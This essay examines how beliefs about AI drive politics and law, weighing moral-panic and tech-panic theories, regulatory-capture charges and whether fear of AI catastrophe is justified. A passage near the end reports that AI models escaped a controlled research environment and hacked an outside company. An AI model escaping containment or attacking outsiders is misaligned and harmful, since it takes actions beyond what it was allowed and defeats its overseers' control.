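# How public misconceptions about AI are used in politics, and what that does to AI safety policy

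## What counts as a misconception, a mobilization and a moral panic

Politicians campaign on public beliefs about artificial intelligence (AI), companies and activists use them in lobbying, and legislatures write some of them into law. Some of these beliefs are true, some are false, and others concern questions on which AI experts disagree.

The mixture matters a good deal for policy on catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass death, or of losing control of AI systems, on a national or global scale. Laws against that risk mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. They are useful only if legislators pass them before the harm happens, so they depend heavily on what voters and politicians believe is coming. Some writers think public fear of AI produces bad laws, while others think no serious safety law will pass without that fear.

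A misconception is a belief that good evidence contradicts. Mobilization is turning a belief, true or false, into organized political action, such as campaigns, donations, votes or bills. A moral panic is an episode in which people treat a person, group or thing as a threat to society out of proportion to the harm it does. A technology panic is a moral panic about a new technology. These are easy to conflate, but each needs its own evidence. Evidence that voters misunderstand AI, for example, does not show that the laws they want come from panic.

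### Three kinds of belief about AI

A common misconception is that a chatbot looks up its answers in a store of ready-made ones. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) discusses a survey in which 44% of regular AI users believed this and only 27% picked the correct description. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous quantity of text which words tend to follow which. In an example from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, quoted by Willison (2023), someone types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and the model responds "Neil Armstrong". The person has really asked which words are most likely to come next, given the statistics of all that text. Many chatbots can now also fetch documents from the web, but the model still produces the reply word by word.

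The same mechanism explains why chatbots state falsehoods with confidence, a common belief that is well supported. A program that produces likely words will sometimes produce a likely-sounding falsehood, in the same fluent tone as everything else. Pew Research Center found that about half of the Americans who get news from chatbots at least sometimes see news there that they think is inaccurate. That finding measures users' impressions rather than the chatbots' error rate, and users can mistake true news for false or false news for true. Mishra has a plausible hunch that the database misconception stops people from seeing the problem at all, since anyone who imagines a store of verified facts has little reason to doubt what comes out of it.

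Contested beliefs are those on which experts disagree. One is that an AI system could be sentient, meaning able to have experiences such as pleasure and pain. Scientists have no agreed theory of what produces experience, so no measurement can establish whether a chatbot is sentient. A chatbot's statements about its own feelings are weak evidence, because it learned to write from the writing of people, who have feelings and often describe them.

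The belief that AI could cause a catastrophe is also contested. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, regard talk of existential risk as inflated, but they acknowledge that some of the field's most revered researchers have warned of it and that thousands of researchers and policymakers have signed open letters calling for a stop or a pause. *From moral panic to pragmatic governance* (2026) calls the fear of human extinction "clearly exaggerated". Both sides know the same technology but disagree about what future systems will be able to do, whether those systems would pursue aims of their own, and whether developers would catch the problem in time. There is no series of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate how often they occur.

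Luccioni and LaCroix treat the scaling hypothesis, the idea that a model's performance rises with its size, as the central issue. They argue that promises of abundance and warnings of doom both presuppose it. That seems only partly right. The warnings depend on AI continuing to get more capable, but that could come from better training methods as well as from bigger models.

Believing that catastrophe is likely, or that it is remote, is not the sort of mistake a fact-check could correct, but a reason someone gives for either belief can be plainly wrong. The database misconception might make a person less worried, since a machine that only recites stored answers doesn't sound dangerous. There is a little evidence that knowledge and worry go together, which counts against the idea that fear of AI is just ignorance. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), people who scored high on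 knowledge of AI accepted its risks more readily and wanted heavier regulation than people who scored low. People who merely claimed expertise had views closer to those of the low scorers. The institute campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, so it has a stake in this result, and a correlation can't show that learning about AI causes concern.

### How a belief becomes a law

Mobilization runs through five steps:

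1. A belief spreads.
2. Someone makes a public claim of it.
3. A party or organized group adopts the claim.
4. The claim brings in votes or money.
5. The claim shapes the text of a law.

An old case from outside technology shows most of the sequence. Between 1937 and 1950, a dozen American states and the District of Columbia passed "sexual psychopath" laws. *Moral Panics* (Goode and Ben-Yehuda, 2009) retells how this happened. A few serious sex crimes occurred in quick succession, and the national press covered them heavily, including magazine articles with titles like "How Safe Is Your Daughter?" Parent-teacher associations held mass meetings, and the head of the FBI called for all-out war on sex criminals. Politicians demanded special sessions, legislatures appointed committees, and most legislatures passed some version of the bill after little debate. Neither the fear nor the law followed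 a rise in sex crimes in any of these places. The account does not establish how many votes or donations anyone gained, a step that is often hard to document.

A claim can also exaggerate a real problem. *Moral Panic Analysis* (Critcher, 2008) describes the American campaign over missing children, which grew rapidly after a boy named Adam Walsh was abducted and murdered in 1981. Campaigners said that 1.5 million children went missing each year. Two federal laws followed, one setting up a national system for recording missing persons and the other a National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Both laws were already in place when journalists began attacking the inflated figures in 1985 and attention faded.

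Mobilization can also rest on a correct belief. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, points out that ordinary neglect and violence against children are all too real, and would have led to condemnation and controls with or without hysterical reporting. A campaign's success is therefore no evidence about whether its claim was true.

Three terms from the study of public opinion help trace a belief along this path. A political entrepreneur is a politician or activist who takes up a new issue to win support. An elite cue is a signal from a party leader or other trusted figure about what supporters should think. Such cues can matter a lot on a technical subject where most voters have no settled view. Salience is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues. If a large majority of voters tell pollsters they favor strict AI rules but vote based on the price of food,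 a politician can ignore their views on AI without losing votes.

The party gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give a particular answer to a survey question. If 60% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans support a rule, the gap is 15 points. The gap can vary between questions on the same subject. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that the parties have converged on concern but still differ on regulation.

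Legal personhood is the status of being able to hold rights and duties in law. Companies have it as well as people, so a company can own a building or be sued, but this doesn't imply that companies have feelings. Whether AI is sentient is therefore a separate question from whether it should be a legal person, though some personhood bans, which are laws that forbid treating AI as a legal person, address both.

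### Cohen's account of moral panic

The sociologist Stanley Cohen gave the idea of moral panic its classic form in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972). His case was the British reaction to some seaside skirmishes in the early 1960s between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. The reaction seemed to him far larger than the fights. Critcher divides Cohen's description of the process into six stages:

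1. A condition, episode, person or group emerges, and people come to define it as a threat to society's values and interests.
2. The mass media present it in a stylized, stereotyped way.
3. Editors, bishops, politicians and other respectable people take a moral stand against it.
4. Accredited experts announce their diagnoses and solutions.
5. The authorities work out ways of coping or, more often, fall back on ones they already have.
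6. The condition disappears, sinks from view, or gets worse and becomes more visible.

Cohen did not think the sequence was inevitable, and it can stop at any point. In the early stages, the media exaggerate what happened, predict terrible consequences if nobody acts, and turn a word like "Mod" into a symbol of menace. This creates a folk devil, a type of person who stands for everything going wrong. Cohen described four groups of actors around the folk devil: the media; the "moral entrepreneurs" who campaign against the behavior; the police, courts and politicians with power to act; and the public, in whose name the others speak.

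Some moral panics lead to new laws, while others survive only as folklore. After the panic over the Mods and Rockers, the authorities strengthened a drugs bill already in progress and introduced another on criminal damage. Cohen thought these measures were as much ritual as remedy, which makes them early examples of what later writers called symbolic law, which expresses a position but changes little in practice.

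The moral panic model fits AI awkwardly in two ways. Its folk devils are people, usually with little power to answer back, whereas AI is a product with rich and well-organized defenders. Garland argues that when the accused can fight back, the episode tends to become a culture war, with two sides condemning each other rather than one society condemning a few outsiders. Garland also distinguishes moral panics, in which people disapprove of a moral threat, from fear of global warming or nuclear disaster, in which people are uncertain about a physical danger. Fear of an AI catastrophe looks more like fear of nuclear disaster. But Garland concedes that the distinction isn't sharp, because arguments about physical danger often end as arguments about how people ought to live.

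### Five criteria, and why one of them is hard

In the first edition of their book (1994), Goode and Ben-Yehuda gave five criteria that an episode must meet to count as a moral panic, rather than a series of stages. The definitions below follow Critcher's summary.

| Criterion | What it requires | What an observer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Heightened worry about the behavior of some group or category | Opinion polls, media coverage, lobbying activity |
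| Hostility | Growing anger at people whom others see as enemies of respectable society | The language of speeches and news; polls on feelings toward the group |
| Consensus | At least some minimum of agreement, in society or a segment of it, that the threat is real and serious | The share of people who agree; the strength of organized opposition |
| Disproportionality | More concern than the objective harm warrants | The level of concern, set against an estimate of the harm |
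| Volatility | A sudden rise and a quick fall | The same polls and coverage, followed over time |

Ordinary tools can measure concern, hostility and consensus, though nobody has fixed how much agreement makes a consensus. Volatility can be measured only in hindsight, because during an episode a panic about to collapse looks the same on a chart as a lasting change of mind.

Judging disproportionality requires comparing the concern with the harm. Critics of the concept say no such comparison is possible. Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, answers them with the case of LSD. In 1966 the chair of a New Jersey drug commission called LSD a greater danger to the country than the Vietnam War. Newspapers reported, based on a shoddy study, that the drug damaged chromosomes, and gave the later refutation much less attention. Alcohol, which does cause delusions and harm fetuses, provoked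 far less outrage at the time. Goode also points out that the critics contradict themselves by saying that nobody can weigh fear against harm while claiming that the fear of LSD was proportionate to its threat.

This comparison is persuasive for LSD because people were already taking LSD and drinking alcohol, so researchers could study the damage from both. The harm from a catastrophe that hasn't happened has to be estimated, and experts disagree about the estimates. Suppose one person puts the chance that AI kills everyone at one in a million and another puts it at 5%. With about 8 billion people alive, the first expects 8,000 deaths on average and the second 400 million. If they looked at the same opinion poll, the first would think the public was overreacting and the second would think it wasn't nearly worried enough, and they couldn't use the poll to settle who was right.

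Goode also offers some outward signs of disproportion: atrocity stories that turn out to be false, rare outcomes presented as typical, words like "plague" and "epidemic", and bills that suspend constitutional guarantees. False stories are the most useful sign because anyone can check them. Heated language is a much weaker sign, since people also use it in real emergencies.

Garland, following Cohen's later work, calls the opposite mistake denial, which is a failure to react to something that deserves a reaction. The criminologist Philip Jenkins, who had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were overblown, set out to debunk the alarm about child pornography on the internet but found that the problem was substantial and neglected. Cohen came to think that the concept of moral panic had a built-in slant. *Whose side were we on?* (Cohen, 2011) argued that moral panics can be good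 or bad and that scholars invariably study the bad ones. In a Vice interview, *Mods, Rockers, Folk Devils, Deviants*, Cohen gave the example of an incest case that people had covered up for two decades, where society needed "a good moral panic".

A particular scare about AI can fairly be called a moral panic if someone has measured the harm and found it small. Applying the label to concern about catastrophic risk as a whole assumes that the danger is small, which is the point in dispute. Luccioni and LaCroix make this assumption when they define a moral panic as outrage far in excess of objective harm and then count warnings of catastrophe as part of one. They may be right that the danger is small, but calling the warnings a panic is not evidence for that.

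### Five questions for judging a case

We can assess a law without first settling how likely a catastrophe is, mostly by answering five narrower questions. Surveys, speeches, campaign records and the statute itself can provide much of the evidence.

1. **Which belief did people use?** Campaigns often mix several, so it helps to pin down the one that carried the argument.
2. **How accurate was it?** It may be a misconception, a contested belief or a well-supported one, and an accurate belief can still come with a made-up number attached.
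3. **Who used it?** This covers politicians, companies and campaign groups, along with whatever votes, money or influence they stood to gain.
4. **What is in the text of the law?** Sponsors' speeches and the title of a bill can promise much more than its clauses deliver.
5. **What does the law do about catastrophic risk?** It might reduce the risk, leave it alone, or get in the way of other measures that would reduce it.

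Legislators can pass a useful safety rule because of a misconception, and they can also start from an accurate belief and pass a law that does nothing. A ban on AI personhood, for example, might keep people legally responsible for what their machines do, which could well be worthwhile, without changing how any company trains or tests a frontier model.

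## The view that fear of AI is a technology panic and leads to bad law

Some opponents of AI regulation answer those questions in much the same way whatever the bill. They say that the belief behind it is exaggerated, that the people spreading the belief gain money or attention, and that the law will block useful products without making anyone safer. A respectable argument supports this view. People feared many earlier technologies, most of those fears look silly now, and a law passed out of fear can stay in force after the fear has faded.

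Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, supplied much of the theory behind this view. The institute's *The high price of regulating AI* sums up his rule, which he calls "permissionless innovation", as letting people experiment unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and using targeted laws against specific abuses. The alternative is a policy led by what Thierer calls "fear of hypothetical worst-case scenarios", a phrase that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes with approval. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, as saying in response to a strong new Chinese model that "Permissionless innovation is how America won the internet."

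### The tech panic cycle

The best-known version of the argument appeared in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. Grady and Castro (2023), in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, looked back at printed books, recorded sound and motion pictures, and found the same four stages each time:

1. Trusting Beginnings. Only inventors and specialists know the technology, and fear is low. Critics can't yet point to any misuse, so they warn of imaginary harms. At the "point of panic", the public and the media start to believe them.
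2. Rising Panic. Threatened industries often lead the charge, politicians repeat the fears in hearings and draft bills, and journalists pile in. Eventually only the most outrageous claims get noticed, which is the "height of hysteria".
3. Deflating Fears. People use the product, like it, and see that the predictions aren't coming true. Scandals still cause "micropanics", but they fade. The stage ends when society has absorbed the technology.
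4. Moving On. The disaster never arrives, and the critics find a newer technology to worry about.

Grady and Castro placed generative AI, meaning programs that produce text, images or music on request, in the second stage and short of the peak. Some of their evidence is good. A campaign group claimed that Microsoft had trained a speech program by secretly listening to people's calls, but the company had used a public archive of recordings. Senator Chris Murphy announced that ChatGPT had decided to teach itself advanced chemistry. ChatGPT had learned chemistry from the text its developers trained it on, not by its own decision, though Murphy was partly right because nobody had deliberately programmed that skill into it.

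Their advice was to "hit pause" on any new law aimed directly at generative AI until the cycle reached its last stage. If a law was necessary before then, it should address actual harms. They expected the objection that AI is unlike books or films, and answered that alarmists make this claim every time.

Grady and Castro grant that some past risks were real but never materialized because "society and markets often adapted". This is a significant concession, because rules can be part of how a society adapts. They themselves think that concerns about age ratings and content warnings have merit.

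### How alarm is supposed to become bad law

A year later, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) made the fullest case that panic about AI leads to bad policy, in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*. They accept that AI "can pose real threats" and that many critics argue calmly. They object to rhetoric designed to terrify people and to its effect on legislators.

The process begins with rewards for extreme claims. An editor at the *Guardian* reported that worst-case AI scenarios drew five times as many readers as best-case ones. The investor Ian Hogarth's column on "God-like AI" was the most-read story in the *Financial Times* that day, and about two months later the British government put him in charge of its AI taskforce. Donors also provide incentives. The foundation Open Philanthropy spent nearly half a billion dollars building up a supply of people to work on the danger of rogue AI.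 These incentives are real, but they are poor evidence that the warnings are false, since think tanks that campaign against regulation also have donors and readers to please.

Some of the rhetoric in the collection is extreme. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field that studies how to keep AI under human control, proposed an international agreement to cap AI training and said governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing a data center. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel wrote that "panic is necessary" and suggested vandalizing the offices of Microsoft and OpenAI. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also cite interviews with early signatories of the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Most interviewees did not expect an apocalypse and cared more about present-day problems, which is a reason not to treat the number of signatures as a count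 of experts who fear extinction.

Politicians then respond to whichever harm looks most prominent, before anyone knows how large it is. By midsummer 2023 legislators had introduced more than 90 AI bills, and by April 2024 there were nearly 600 in the states and nearly 100 in Congress. A report commissioned by the State Department compared advanced models to weapons of mass destruction and recommended outlawing those above a certain level of computing power. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues warn that laws made when fear was at its peak have been among America's worst, citing the wartime internment of Japanese Americans.

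The argument is weakest in linking fear of catastrophe to actual laws. The bill counts cover AI bills of every kind. The three writers' main examples of what lawmakers were threatening to do are Italy's month-long ban on ChatGPT, which was about privacy, and proposals by Senator Josh Hawley that dealt largely with privacy, children and foreign adversaries. They acknowledge that most governments had not acted on the calls for drastic controls. Thierer's *Colorado's AI Law Is a Cautionary Tale for the Nation* describes a rushed statute that left legislators scrambling to fix their mistakes. That may well be fair, but the law dealt with discrimination by automated systems in areas such as hiring and lending. It is evidence that states can write clumsy AI laws, but it provides little evidence about laws on catastrophic risk.

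Weiss-Blatt also wrote, in a newsletter item listed in Reletter's *AI PANIC*, that years of extinction narratives "failed to resonate with the public". This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 paper's claim that extreme rhetoric has "a real influence on politicians and public opinion". Perhaps the rhetoric influenced politicians but not voters, in which case the process looks more like ordinary lobbying than a panic.

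Both papers also argue that talk of extinction crowds out more immediate problems. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes experiments by Hoes and Gilardi on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain that suggest otherwise. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. The experiments measured individual concern, so extinction could still crowd out other topics in a newspaper or a legislature, where space and time are limited.

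### Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

The part of this view that holds up best is that safety rules cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. Complying with a rule takes testers, lawyers and paperwork, and much of that expense is the same for a large company as for a small one. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was bringing in revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year in August 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). A rule that cost $10 million a year to follow would take about 0.015% of that revenue, but half the revenue of a start-up with sales of $20 million.

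Sacks has used this argument to accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture. Economists usually use that term for an agency that comes to serve the industry it is supposed to police, but Sacks uses it for a company that seeks rules its smaller rivals can't afford. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported that in October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks repeated the charge in November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for binding federal rules. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," Sacks wrote in a post quoted by VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. He added that the plan would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use.

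Sacks also objects that regulation would cause delay. In August he said a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait for driver's licenses, and that models would queue for approval while China pressed ahead. Kahn replies that China already has stricter rules than the United States on some matters, such as labeling AI-generated content, and that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The restaurant example is a decent answer to the claim that regulation destroys competition, but a weaker answer to the objection about delay, because restaurants are not racing against China.

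The strength of the cost argument depends on whom a law covers. Amodei says that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models. Such an exemption would save the start-up in the example its entire $10 million, but a company just above the line would still pay the full cost. Exempting small models could also leave a safety gap. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and modify, possibly leaving few safeguards in place. Extending the law to those models would close the gap but burden small firms.

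None of this shows how dangerous AI is. Sacks's argument is a good reason to read the thresholds in a bill closely, but it gives little reason to think the danger is imaginary, since a rule can help large companies and still prevent a disaster.

### Did the alarm fade?

According to the cycle, people should stop fearing a technology once they get used to it. Chatbots became everyday tools after 2023, so fear of AI should be subsiding by now.

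For a while, the panic over AI seemed to have reached the deflating stage of the cycle, at least in Washington. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Trump officials commonly believed at the time that people were dramatically overstating AI's capabilities.

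*AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) describes an online panic that September, after millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the probability of human extinction. For *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) attended an ordinary meeting between a member of Congress and constituents in suburban New Jersey, where neighbors asked about self-improving machines taking over the world. Even writers who think the fear is overblown agree that it is intense. *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (Hammer, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans said AI could destroy humanity, and *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026) compares the fear to the panic over Covid.

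The forecast had already been wrong once. In April, *The Creeping Hysteria Over Artificial Intelligence* (Hagemann, 2017) used an earlier version of the same cycle, first drawn up for privacy scares, and reported that Thierer placed AI in the "rising panic" stage. Hagemann thought the peak would probably come sooner than many people expected and that the frenzy would "inevitably pass". Hagemann's evidence of frenzy was a survey of 2,200 adults in which 73% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans wanted national rules on AI. But people can want rules without being hysterical, and Hagemann could only guess at the respondents' reasons, suggesting self-driving cars, privacy and jobs.

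The cycle has no timetable, so a defender can say that the peak still lies ahead, or that generative AI started a new cycle. Grady and Castro date the height of hysteria over novels to 1863–1897, four centuries after Gutenberg, so a few years of persistent alarm about AI can't refute the theory. But without a timetable, the theory is not much use to legislators. A legislator who took Grady and Castro's advice in 2023 would still be waiting for the alarm to pass, with no way to tell how much longer that would take. If the alarm persists because the danger is real, following the advice would mean never legislating.

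Alarm about AI has not reliably produced hasty law either. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that the industry's warnings in September met "political intransigence in Washington". VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for oversight that month.

### What past false alarms can show

People have predicted disaster from new technologies many times, and the disaster has rarely come. That record might be a reason to doubt the next prediction, even if the cycle is useless as a forecast.

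The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is evidence against the danger, but weaker evidence than it looks. If AI had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, independent of other years, the chance of ten years without one would be 0.99^10, or about 90%.

We can also work out how much a quiet decade should change someone's mind. Imagine a person who starts out undecided, giving equal odds to a 1% annual risk and to no risk at all. Ten quiet years are certain if there is no risk and 90.4% likely if there is. The person's belief in the risk should therefore fall from 50% to 0.904 / (0.904 + 1), or about 47%. Higher risks fare worse:

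| Annual chance of catastrophe | Chance of ten quiet years | Belief in that risk afterwards, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 47% |
| 5% | 60% | 37% |
| 10% | 35% | 26% |
| 20% | 11% | 10% |

Years without a disaster are strong evidence against predictions that one will come very soon, but barely any evidence against the view that one is unlikely but possible. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who predicted in 1951 that human life would end before the century did unless the world united under a single government. His prediction failed, which discredits his confidence but doesn't show that the danger was small. If the chance of nuclear annihilation had been 1% a year, humanity would still have had about a 61% chance of reaching 2000.

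The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same every year. For AI, this assumption favors the skeptics, because most of the warnings are about systems more capable than today's, and ten safe years with weak systems are little evidence of how safe stronger ones would be.

A similar problem affects the comparison with other technologies. Suppose history offered twenty technology scares, all of them false. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb, puts the chance that the next one is true at 1 in 22, or about 4.5%. Even a 4.5% chance of mass death would justify a great deal of precaution. The twenty cases would also have to resemble the new one, and Grady and Castro chose theirs from the creative industries. Their history is a good reason to doubt that AI will kill off music, but it is weak evidence about risks that novels never posed, such as breaking into a company's computers.

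### What could separate a real danger from a panic

Believers in the panic view can fairly reply that the same arithmetic could be used to defend any fear. If someone put the annual chance of an alien invasion at 1%, ten years without one would barely lower that estimate either. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* adds that the unknowns multiply the further ahead we look, so planning around distant forecasts is impractical. Precaution can also do harm. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues argue that fear of nuclear weapons spread to nuclear power and held back a cheap source of energy for decades.

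This reply is right that the calculation gives no reason to believe in a 1% risk. It shows only that an uneventful decade is a bad reason to dismiss one. People who want a law to address the risk need evidence that would be different if the risk were not real.

Capability tests provide some evidence on whether the fear is justified. Most stories of AI catastrophe require systems that can carry out long tasks without help. The research group METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *AI 157 Burn the Boats*, a commentary from early 2026, reports a result of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. It warns that the figure is very noisy, but says progress had been faster than many predictions, including forecaster Ajeya Cotra's prediction of 24 hours by the end of the year. A long stall in these results would favor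 the skeptics. Continued growth would be consistent with the warnings but wouldn't confirm them, because a test of a system's abilities doesn't establish how it will behave.

Incidents are more direct evidence of how AI systems behave. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest training runs on hold while it added monitoring and tighter controls. The incident was far from a catastrophe, but it confirmed one step in the argument that AI could cause one, which is that AI systems can escape the environment meant to contain them and attack outsiders. A skeptic can fairly answer that OpenAI tightened its controls in response, which is the kind of adaptation Grady and Castro describe.

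A single near miss can't decide between these readings, but a series of them could. If escapes became rarer as models grew more capable, that would be good evidence that ordinary engineering was keeping up. If they became more frequent or harder to detect, the case for treating the fear as a panic would be much weaker. Someone would have to collect the reports, and companies have obvious reasons to withhold embarrassing ones. A law requiring companies to disclose such incidents would be narrow, fairly cheap and limited to events that have already happened. But it would still be a new AI law, so a legislature that was waiting for the alarm to fade before passing any would delay this one too.

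## The view that AI companies feed the fear and gain from it

Sacks accuses Anthropic of spreading fear to win rules that its small rivals can't afford to follow. Many critics on the left also think AI companies profit from fear, but they want tougher laws for those companies. They say warnings of catastrophe impress investors by making a product sound powerful, and distract people from harm the companies are already doing.

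After the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* made an early version of this argument. It pointed out that Elon Musk and the cryptocurrency magnate Sam Bankman-Fried kept their names in the press by warning of an AI apocalypse, though they might also have believed it. The idea is now called "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech defined as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Richard Seymour took up the term in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September and warned that AI could wipe out humanity.

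### From a vague word to a powerful machine

Luccioni and LaCroix, who give the fullest version of the argument, start with the word "AI". People use it for chatbots, programs that look for tumors in scans, a field of research, and superintelligent machines that don't exist. No agreed definition covers all of these, and what is true of one may be false of another. Calling something "AI" is also partly a compliment, since it implies that the thing is intelligent.

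Luccioni and LaCroix's clearest example is about the climate. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said in 2026 that "we're going to use a lot more fossil fuel" but advised anyone who wants a sustainable future to "lean into AI". They argue that the programs that help most with climate research are mainly small predictive ones, while companies are building data centers mainly for large language models. Calling both "AI" makes it seem that the benefits of the small programs could excuse the emissions of the large ones.

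On this view, people who fear "AI" in general treat this whole assortment as a single agent with a will of its own. That picture benefits the companies, because a machine that could end civilization must be extremely powerful, and a company that owns such a machine must be worth a lot of money. Protesters who carry pictures of killer robots therefore help advertise the companies' product. Arguing about a machine that might exist one day also leaves the public with less attention for power grids, water, working conditions and copyright.

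*Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) is a close reading of the language in 31 prominent texts on AI, most of them from the year after ChatGPT's release. Thirteen were by enthusiasts and ten by people who feared catastrophe. Across the sample, the texts tended to describe AI as acting on its own and to leave out the people who build it. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) describes a related habit it calls "glosslighting", in which researchers borrow a human word for a narrow technical process, enjoy its everyday associations, and deny having implied them. Both papers describe how people write, but neither shows that such wording makes readers more afraid or raises AI companies' share prices.

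Luccioni and LaCroix go too far when they conclude that if "AI" isn't a unified class of technologies, policy on it will "necessarily" fail. "Drug" covers both aspirin and heroin, and legislators write different rules for different drugs. Laws on catastrophic risk are mostly limited in a similar way, to frontier AI. Luccioni and LaCroix object that a 2023 executive order, which set reporting duties for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, was out of date almost immediately. That is a good objection to the threshold, but a government can revise it. They themselves praise the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, which governments adopted while the science was still developing and whose expert panels proposed amendments for decades.

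### An inverted moral panic

In Cohen's model, respectable people raise the alarm about a group of outsiders. Luccioni and LaCroix think the panic over AI differs in two ways. The alarm comes mainly from industry leaders, including chief executives, chief scientists and major investors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its target is also an imagined machine rather than a group of people. Luccioni and LaCroix describe this machine as a "fictional, hyper-capable, anthropomorphic projection of commercial software products".

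Luccioni and LaCroix explain why the industry would feed fear of AI by drawing on *Policing the Crisis* (1978), a study of the British alarm over mugging by Stuart Hall and four colleagues. They take from it the idea that in unstable times, officials and the media play up a visible stand-in for society's troubles, and the public directs its anger at the stand-in and accepts more central control. They argue that the runaway machine is now the stand-in, so people who might have been angry about polluted air or copied artwork worry about superintelligence instead. People also come to see AI as a technical problem that only experts can solve, and many of those experts work for the companies.

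The comparison is flawed because fear of a runaway machine can hurt the AI companies, which would own the machine, while a panic about muggers doesn't hurt the police. Anyone who really believes in the runaway machine has an obvious reason to want the companies stopped, and thousands of people have signed letters asking for more or less that.

### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

The claim that industry leaders are the main source of the alarm is also doubtful. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or some similarly permanent loss of human control. Luccioni and LaCroix acknowledge such warnings but give them little weight in their account of the panic.

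Several people gave up or risked money or status to warn about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's highest prize for work on the methods behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Yann LeCun, who shared the prize with Hinton, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried, which suggests that owning part of an AI company isn't enough to make someone predict doom.

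Alexander also shows that some executives held these views long before they had anything to sell. Amodei took part in a long discussion about the risk of superintelligence in 2013, two years before OpenAI's founding and well before Anthropic's. This is strong evidence that Amodei did not invent the danger to raise money. It is weaker evidence against Jacobin's version of the argument, because Seymour accepts that Coxon and others believe what they say, and a sincere warning can still raise a share price.

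A chief executive's prediction of catastrophe is no evidence either way if the executive would make it whether or not the danger was real. A warning that costs the speaker $2 million is better evidence that the speaker believes it, though the speaker could still be wrong. Marcus (2026) takes roughly this approach to Coxon in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Marcus rejects the extinction scenario and thinks the constant focus on it has made matters worse, but treats Coxon as a useful witness to what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic believe.

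### Do the companies gain?

*AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes the most careful case for a sales motive. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering stock market listings that could value them at a trillion dollars, and such valuations make sense only if investors believe the technology is extraordinary. Serazio thinks talk of extinction helps sell that belief, "intentional or not", but accepts that the risk may also be real.

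The claim that fear works as advertising for AI is plausible for investors, but less so for everyone else. Serazio, who calls AI "deeply unpopular", studied more than 70 television commercials for it and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. Companies use their advertising to tell people that AI can help with tasks such as organizing a book club. They hardly use fear, which would be odd if it were good advertising.

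It is also unclear whether alarm caused the investment boom. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT impressed people, so investors put in more money and other people became more frightened. Investment and fear would then rise together even if neither affected the other. Comparing how investors respond to prominent warnings and to new products could help separate these explanations.

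The companies' lobbying also fits poorly with the theory that they raise alarm to obtain rules that would crush small competitors. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on catastrophic risk, a year after its chief executive signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Opposing the bill makes more sense if a company wants the prestige of a dangerous product without the restrictions.

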